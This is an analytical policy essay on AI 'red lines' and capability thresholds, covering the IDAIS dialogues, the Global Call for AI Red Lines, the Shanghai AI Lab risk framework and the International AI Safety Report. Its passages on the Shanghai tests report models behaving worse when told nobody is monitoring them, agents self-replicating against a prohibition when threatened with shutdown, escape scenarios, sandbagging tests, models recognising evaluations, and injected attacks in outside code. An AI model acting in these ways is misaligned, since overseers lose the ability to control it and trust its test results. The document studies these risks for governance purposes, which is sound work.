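Premier Li Qiang said at the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that AI development should have a red line that must not be crossed. He was speaking about people keeping control of machines, and did not set out a test for whether the line had been crossed. Li also opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to Concordia AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan that China issued there proposed grading and testing AI risks, which is closer to the risk grades in China's official safety framework than to a list of prohibitions. The most specific Chinese red lines have come from scientists and research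 institutes.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists who proposed the red line on copying were taking part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. At the second, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists:

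- autonomous replication or improvement;
- power seeking;
- helping people develop weapons, including biological and chemical ones;
- cyberattacks;
- deception.

Concordia AI counts 24 signatories. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI and British government officials. Andrew Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who later helped lead CnAISDA, signed too.

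The list overlaps with the companies' early frameworks on weapons, cyberattacks and replication. The scientists included deception before at least one company, Google DeepMind, which did not add deceptive alignment to its framework until February 2025. The bigger difference is who was supposed to act. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* compared its proposal to the coordination that helped prevent nuclear war, and offered red lines as "an international coordination mechanism".

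Two months later Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, spoke at the Seoul summit. In a transcript published by Concordia AI, he defined red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". The companies in Seoul used the same adjective when they promised to say when risks would be "deemed intolerable", but they left that judgement to each company rather than to the international community.

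The scientists discussed enforcement in Venice in September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their proposal for international emergency agreements, under which national safety authorities would commit to model registration and disclosures. The next dialogue, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, addressed misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Hinton and Yao among the participants and reports a call for international cooperation at the meeting.

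### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A much broader group took up the term on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign led by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reported more than 200 signatories at the launch, and the campaign later counted more than 300. The signatories include former heads of state, Nobel laureates in several fields, and the Chinese scientists Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng.

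Staff of the leading American developers signed as individuals, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Their employers are not on the list of organisations. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is on it, although trackers had found no safety framework from the company. Signing committed Z.ai to little, because the campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any specific one.

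Six of its ten examples concern how people use AI:

- decisions to launch nuclear weapons;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- systems that pretend to be human;
- harm to children;
- manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts.

The other four concern AI systems' ability to conduct dangerous cyberattacks, help make weapons of mass destruction, replicate or improve themselves without authorisation, and keep running after people have lost control of them. These are much closer to the dangers in companies' frameworks. A capability test could not settle whether a government may use AI for social scoring, since quite a modest system could do it.

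The campaign presents company frameworks as an early form of red line. As evidence, it quotes OpenAI's promise to halt development above a critical level of cyberattack ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But the campaign defines a red line as something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". OpenAI's promise allows development to resume once safeguards are specified, so by that definition it is a capability threshold rather than a red line.

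Campaigners had hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but governments there set no threshold for severe risk.

### How the Shanghai framework combines the terms

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. They use "red line" for an unacceptable outcome and "yellow line" for an early warning of one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two organisations meant it as an example for developers to adopt, so it isn't binding.

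An assessor places a model in a risk zone in four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that would be unacceptable. One of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
2. Work out how it could come about. The assessor considers where people will use the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause the harm (the threat source), and which abilities would make it possible (the enabling capability).
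3. Test those abilities. For biology, the tests include WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research.
4. Choose a zone. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model normally and monitor it. In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

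The last few words allow a developer to leave the red zone by reducing the risk, so this red line does not permanently forbid a model. It works like a capability threshold combined with a promise to halt.

#### What came from the companies

The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper the laboratory cites as its guide. The paper presents the line as a way to "complement and extend" existing schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The laboratory's first technical report also cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in its opening lines. China's official framework, by contrast, names no source for its passage on weapons.

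| | Shanghai framework, July 2025 | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Yellow line, drawn from a threat scenario | Tests that give warning a sixfold increase in effective compute before the danger | "High" level, below "critical" |
| What triggers a halt | Risk in the red zone | A dangerous ability without matching safeguards | "High" for deployment; "critical" for development |
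| How work can resume | Reduce the risk enough | Put the safeguards in place | Reduce the risk enough, or have safeguards ready |
| Who applies it | Any developer that chooses to; the laboratory tests other companies' models | Anthropic | OpenAI |

There is strong evidence that the Shanghai researchers borrowed from the developers. The result is what Dolowitz and Marsh call a combination, because it joins the companies' warning levels and conditional halts with a Chinese colour scheme and a broader analysis of how people use a model. English-speaking researchers had also mixed the terms. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses "red lines" for the levels at which companies must pause, so the Shanghai usage could have foreign as well as Chinese sources.

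#### The laboratory's tests of 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the models reached the red zone.

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles and complete attacks without human help | All green |
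| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusal of dangerous requests | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people or other models through conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaving differently when unmonitored | All green |
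| Self-replication | Deploying copies of itself without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

The researchers did not assign collusion to a zone because it depends on how many systems interact, so they could not judge it from one model's abilities. Their conclusion on biology is much like the ambiguous results Anthropic reported in 2026.

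One experiment shows how much the position of the yellow line matters. The researchers told each model that advancing its abilities was central to its purpose and that safety rules might get in the way. They then tried to trick it into giving harmful answers, telling it in some trials that it was under evaluation and in others that nobody was monitoring it. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 13 per cent of the single-message attacks when told it was being monitored, and to 35 per cent when told it was not. Most other models showed little or no increase.

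The laboratory's safety score for this test is 1 minus the increase, so an increase of 22 percentage points gives a score of 0.78. DeepSeek-R1 still stayed in the green zone. A second test, in which models judged whether answers were safe, showed no such problem. But a different assessor could reasonably have put the model in the yellow zone based on the first result alone.

The self-replication test reported in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between the Shanghai and Beijing red lines. The researchers put AI agents in charge of an online service that could become overloaded and did not tell them to copy themselves. Some agents launched far more copies than they needed, while others that were equally capable kept to the limits. When the researchers threatened an agent with shutdown, it sometimes tried to replicate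 despite a prohibition. On a literal reading, agents that copy themselves without explicit approval would cross the Beijing scientists' red line, but no model went beyond yellow under the Shanghai scheme.

#### Later versions

For version 1.5, released in February 2026, Liu and colleagues tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested models from Zhipu and MiniMax, so outsiders were checking two Seoul signatories that had not published their own thresholds. The report added a harder replication scenario, in which an automatic process repeatedly shuts down the service and an agent may try to escape by setting up an independent copy elsewhere. Its overview table describes the experiments but does not assign zones.

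Version 1.5 also reports tests of safeguards, which matter a great deal if a threshold lets developers continue once these are in place. In one experiment, agents used outside code that contained hidden attacks. A written safety reminder cut the attacks' success rate from 95 to 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88 to 87 per cent for Kimi K2. Developers therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked on another company's model will work on theirs.

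The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, by which time the 2025 results were out of date. In August, Concordia AI reported in the headline of an *AI Safety in China* update that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

### Arguments over verification, timing and control

Red lines suit treaties because rival states can agree on which disasters to avoid without first agreeing on how to test a model. The Global Call describes them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and cites Cold War weapons treaties. But one of its examples, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

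The campaign's better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. A dangerous AI model would be easier to hide, because it is a set of copyable files. Campaigners answer that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could audit AI systems, while national regulators license developers and punish violations. That might work for companies that sell their models openly, but it would be much less reliable against a state that trained a model in secret.

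A red line can also be set too late to prevent harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that genuine loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed, when a catastrophe might already have begun. Supporters of red lines can respond by forbidding an earlier step, as the scientists in Beijing did with self-copying. But someone then has to decide what test result counts as that step, which means the red line depends on a threshold.

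*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that rules against particular outputs can never be complete, because developers discover new dangers only after they occur. It proposes basing red lines on the reasoning patterns that lead a model to dangerous outputs. This is a good argument against companies' lists of banned content, but a weaker one against the five Beijing red lines, which are broad enough to cover many new cases, though their breadth makes them harder to apply.

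Capability thresholds appeal mainly because a developer can test for them before anyone comes to harm. They also let people use a powerful model if its safeguards are good enough. Critics object that developers write the thresholds, test their own models and can change the rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general pledge to pause. Companies also commit to different responses when a model reaches a threshold, ranging from pausing development to deleting the model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

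Developers can reply that thresholds should change as the science of testing does, and that Anthropic explained its changes publicly. These are fair reasons to revise a threshold, but they hardly justify letting the developer alone decide. Governments could set thresholds themselves, as South Korea did for computation.

It is also harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold than supporters of thresholds suggest. The Shanghai laboratory could not determine, for most models, whether they had crossed the yellow line for biology, and DeepSeek-R1 behaved worse when told that nobody was monitoring it. A model that recognises a test might pass it and still be dangerous. International inspectors would face the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer red lines.

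The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a red line with thresholds. It bans chemical weapons outright and separately sets quantities above which factories must declare certain chemicals, such as 30 tonnes a year for some with large industrial uses. States can revise details like these without reopening the ban. An AI treaty could likewise forbid the release of models that help amateurs make biological weapons, and set the tests and pass marks in a technical annex.

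### Defining red lines by thresholds

Some campaigners have moved in this direction since 2025. The Global Call proposes harmonising and strengthening companies' definitions of critical capabilities and turning their Seoul promises into "shared risk thresholds". Its example for cyberattacks, which is fairly specific, would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that can carry out a complete attack on well-defended critical infrastructure, or that can find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A testing institute could design an experiment for either capability, although the word "uncontrolled" could still allow release with safeguards.

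*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* attempts something similar for a vaguer danger, loss of control, which it defines as a misaligned motive, an ability to cause harm and evasion of monitoring, all present at once. Testers can look for each factor in a simulation before a real disaster. The paper acknowledges that its simulations need to be more realistic.

The latest attempt, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), covers open-weight models and adopts the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. Concordia AI and Z.ai produced the paper jointly. It comes closer to a safety framework than anything trackers had found from Z.ai by June 2026, but it makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.ai to following them.

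Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a model that stays on its developer's servers. Suppose two models would give equally useful advice on making a toxin without their safeguards. The developer of the hosted model can block the requests and close suspicious accounts. Once the other model is public, a skilled team can remove its safeguards and share the altered version with people who couldn't have made it themselves. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could produce.

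A model in the paper's green zone may have a full open release. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. The paper's example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Outside security partners examined the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

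Tse and colleagues add another factor, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. A country where DNA suppliers screen their orders might safely accept a model that would be too dangerous elsewhere. Including resilience is sensible for estimating risk but awkward for a red line, because people in either place can download an open model. Tse and colleagues also leave each developer to weigh the risks of release against the benefits, and they expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. Negotiators would have to settle that disagreement before a treaty's red line could apply to everyone.

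## The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a scientific study of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. In May 2024, the report discussed developers' frameworks in part of one paragraph. It later called the developers' approach by a general name, the "if-then commitment", meaning a promise to take a particular action if a particular condition arises. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. In February 2026, the report listed the spread of frameworks among the main developments of the past year.

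### Who writes it, and on what terms

Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, has chaired every edition of the report. The British government commissioned the work and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair. Independent researchers write the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on drafts.

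These terms separate the report from government positions. The writers have full discretion over the content, and they summarise evidence without recommending specific policies. By 2026 they also stated that the panel gives only technical feedback. All three editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's nominee can therefore comment on a passage about capability thresholds without committing China to anything.

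| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| China | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yi Zeng | On the panel |
| South Korea | Kyoung Mu Lee, Seoul National University | Kyoung Mu Lee | On the panel |
| United States | Saif Khan, Department of Commerce | Saif Khan | Not listed |
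| Chinese and Korean companies among the reviewers | None listed | Zhipu | NAVER and LG AI Research |

Bengio's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of countries at 29, and the United States is the one missing from the earlier list. The United States and China both nominated panel members for the first two editions, which discuss thresholds. Nominating a scientist commits a government to much less than signing a summit text, and the two countries have never both signed one that discusses thresholds.

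Several contributors already knew the developers' approach well. Paul Christiano, who helped originate responsible scaling policies, was a senior adviser to the interim report before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. The Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have advised all three editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI has helped write them.

### Part of a paragraph in May 2024

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described "voluntary pre-defined capabilities thresholds" as an increasingly common practice among developers. The passage, at the end of a section on risk management, cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 frameworks and an international risk management standard, but no study of whether thresholds work.

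The International AI Safety Report identified one advantage of capability thresholds, that people can observe them before anyone has developed the capability. According to the report, more research was needed to find out whether keeping to a set of thresholds would hold risk to an acceptable level, and whether developers could specify the right thresholds in advance.

Elsewhere, the interim report described a different way to set limits. Nuclear regulators make operators estimate the chance of certain accidents and keep it below a fixed figure, such as one in a million for a release of radioactivity beyond the plant. According to the report, a key advantage is that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas under a company framework the developer decides. The report also warned that competition could make it hard for one developer to commit to strict standards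 alone. In 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its general pledge to pause.

### "If-then commitments" in January 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists if-then commitments in a table of 26 practices for managing risk and gives responsible scaling policies as the example. Its glossary defines if-then commitments more broadly, as "conditional agreements, frameworks, or regulations" that specify what must happen under certain conditions. A law that closes a factory when pollution reaches a set level would qualify. The "then" can be any action, so the definition doesn't require a promise to halt.

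The International AI Safety Report linked this approach to the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless, but those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. For example, a government that fears AI will soon help amateurs make pathogens could agree on strict controls now and impose them only when a test shows that a model gives amateurs real help. The report said that such frameworks "may reduce" the dilemma.

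Such a rule can be no more reliable than the test that triggers it. The same report called current evaluation methods immature and warned that a model could pass them and still be unsafe. The government in this example would still have to act on uncertain evidence, but the uncertainty would now be about what a test result means.

The International AI Safety Report also compares capability, risk and compute thresholds in its section on risk management. It reuses much of the interim report's wording on capability thresholds but makes weaker claims for them, describing capabilities as observable and measurable only "to some extent" and adding that measuring them "is not a full risk assessment". It calls compute thresholds an unreliable proxy for risk, though one that is easy to measure long before any harm occurs.

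The International AI Safety Report concluded that most of the risk management practices it described were not yet validated, standardised or widely used. It listed "sensible risk thresholds" among the areas where researchers broadly agreed that progress would help.

The January 2025 report used a company's rating of its own model as evidence of growing biological risk. It noted that a major AI company had raised its assessment of its best model from "low" to "medium", labels that OpenAI had used in its 2023 framework. The report also cited other evidence, including experiments in which an AI system sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons.

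### Twelve companies

Bengio's team began to publish shorter updates because AI was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), was published on 25 November. It covered risk management and reported that three leading developers had recently applied enhanced safeguards.

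The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is some of the best evidence in the series that if-then commitments can affect what companies do. The companies did not wait for proof of danger. But they ran the tests themselves, and the example doesn't show how well the added safeguards worked.

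The second update also contains the figure that governments have found easiest to repeat. The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the full text, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The wording has since varied:

- In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), the Australian government wrote that 12 companies had published frameworks in 2025, which makes all of them sound new.
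- In the February 2026 edition, Bengio's team wrote that 12 companies had "published or updated" frameworks in 2025.

METR's list of 12 companies includes NAVER, whose framework has two versions, dated 2024 and 2026. If the International AI Safety Report counted the same companies, "published or updated" in 2025 may not be accurate for all of them. The discrepancy is small, but a reader of the Australian page could easily conclude that frameworks were invented in 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also passed on the warning that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed.

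### Doubts about tests and safeguards in 2026

By February 2026 the section on risk management practices ran to 15 pages. The International AI Safety Report found that companies vary widely in how they reduce risk, which safeguards they use and how much information they share about these measures. Two companies counted among the 12 can therefore make quite different commitments.

An if-then commitment can fail because tests miss a dangerous ability or because safeguards don't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests have become more likely to miss dangerous abilities because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but their success rate was still relatively high, and one project had collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

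OpenAI's first open-weight models since 2019 illustrate both problems. OpenAI trained versions of them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that even these did not reach its high capability thresholds. This is a sensible test to run before a release that nobody can reverse, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI's staff tried as hard as a real attacker would. The International AI Safety Report also cites other research in which people disabled models' safeguards by retraining them.

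Policymakers aren't in a good position to judge such claims. The International AI Safety Report concluded that they have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well different safeguards work. It also noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some company practices into legal requirements, so those governments are legislating before this evidence is available.

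### "General-purpose AI" as another name for the frontier

The International AI Safety Report mostly covers "general-purpose AI". The interim report said that this type of AI had advanced especially fast and that its risks were less well understood. It left out narrow AI, such as a system that only screens job applications, partly for lack of time.

The International AI Safety Report focuses on nearly the same models that British officials called frontier AI. The interim report concentrates on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. The January 2025 report's glossary equates frontier AI with "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Using the term "general-purpose AI" doesn't weaken the idea of a capability threshold, because a threshold depends on what a model can do.

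The January 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage alongside weapons and loss of control, so company frameworks addressed only part of its subject. The 2026 report dropped those first four topics and focused on "emerging risks" that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities". It argued that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Its list of risks is closer to the developers' own, although it still includes effects on jobs and human autonomy.

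### How far the report has carried the idea

In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, described "dangerous capability thresholds and 'if-then' safety commitments" as practical approaches to reducing severe failures. This is the clearest sign that the report spreads the developers' vocabulary. He also called the world's risk management frameworks immature and short of numerical benchmarks. As Stone would predict, the idea reached a minister without being institutionalised, and the New Delhi summit, which India hosted that same month, set no thresholds.

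In a foreword to the interim report, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped the work would lead to ways of reducing risk that were "acceptable and tailored to the specific context" of developed and developing countries. This is close to a request for localisation in Acharya's sense. The safety duties that his ministry later administered under the AI Basic Act include no capability threshold, unlike the developers' frameworks.

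There is little sign that the report was the source of the main texts on thresholds. The British guide came out before Bengio's team started writing, and the companies made their Seoul commitments in the same month as the interim report. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework came later, but its researchers cited the companies and METR directly. Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner, is linked to Bengio's team through Kwan Yee Ng, a member of the writing group, but it had many other ways to learn about the companies' policies.

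The report probably matters most to governments that have no AI developers or testing institutes of their own. Chile, Kenya and Rwanda have nominees on the panel. Their officials can read about capability thresholds in a document their own expert has reviewed, without relying on a company's account.

### Scientific standing for an untested practice

A critic of the companies could object to this neutral setting. In the January 2025 table, if-then commitments appear near safety cases, the structured arguments that developers of aircraft and railway systems make to show that their products are acceptably safe. Those industries have long used safety cases, whereas the first company framework was 16 months old. A minister skimming the table could think the two practices were equally well tested. The figure of 12 companies may add to this impression, because it counts the companies that have written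 a framework and doesn't measure what any framework has achieved.

The text better supports the alternative view, that the review shows how little evidence there is for company practice. The International AI Safety Report has questioned thresholds since its first edition, and by 2026 it had added specific reasons to doubt both the tests and the safeguards. A report meant to promote the companies' approach would be unlikely to mention that models can recognise when they are being tested. However, the count is easier to repeat than the doubts, which are spread over several chapters.

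Because of the rule against recommendations, the International AI Safety Report can state that policymakers lack information but can't tell governments to demand it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) went further. It concluded that company frameworks "have weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It also urged Anthropic, the company with the oldest framework, to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of its policy. That version weakened the policy and took effect in the same month that Bengio's team published the report's 2026 edition, which surveyed if-then commitments for governments.
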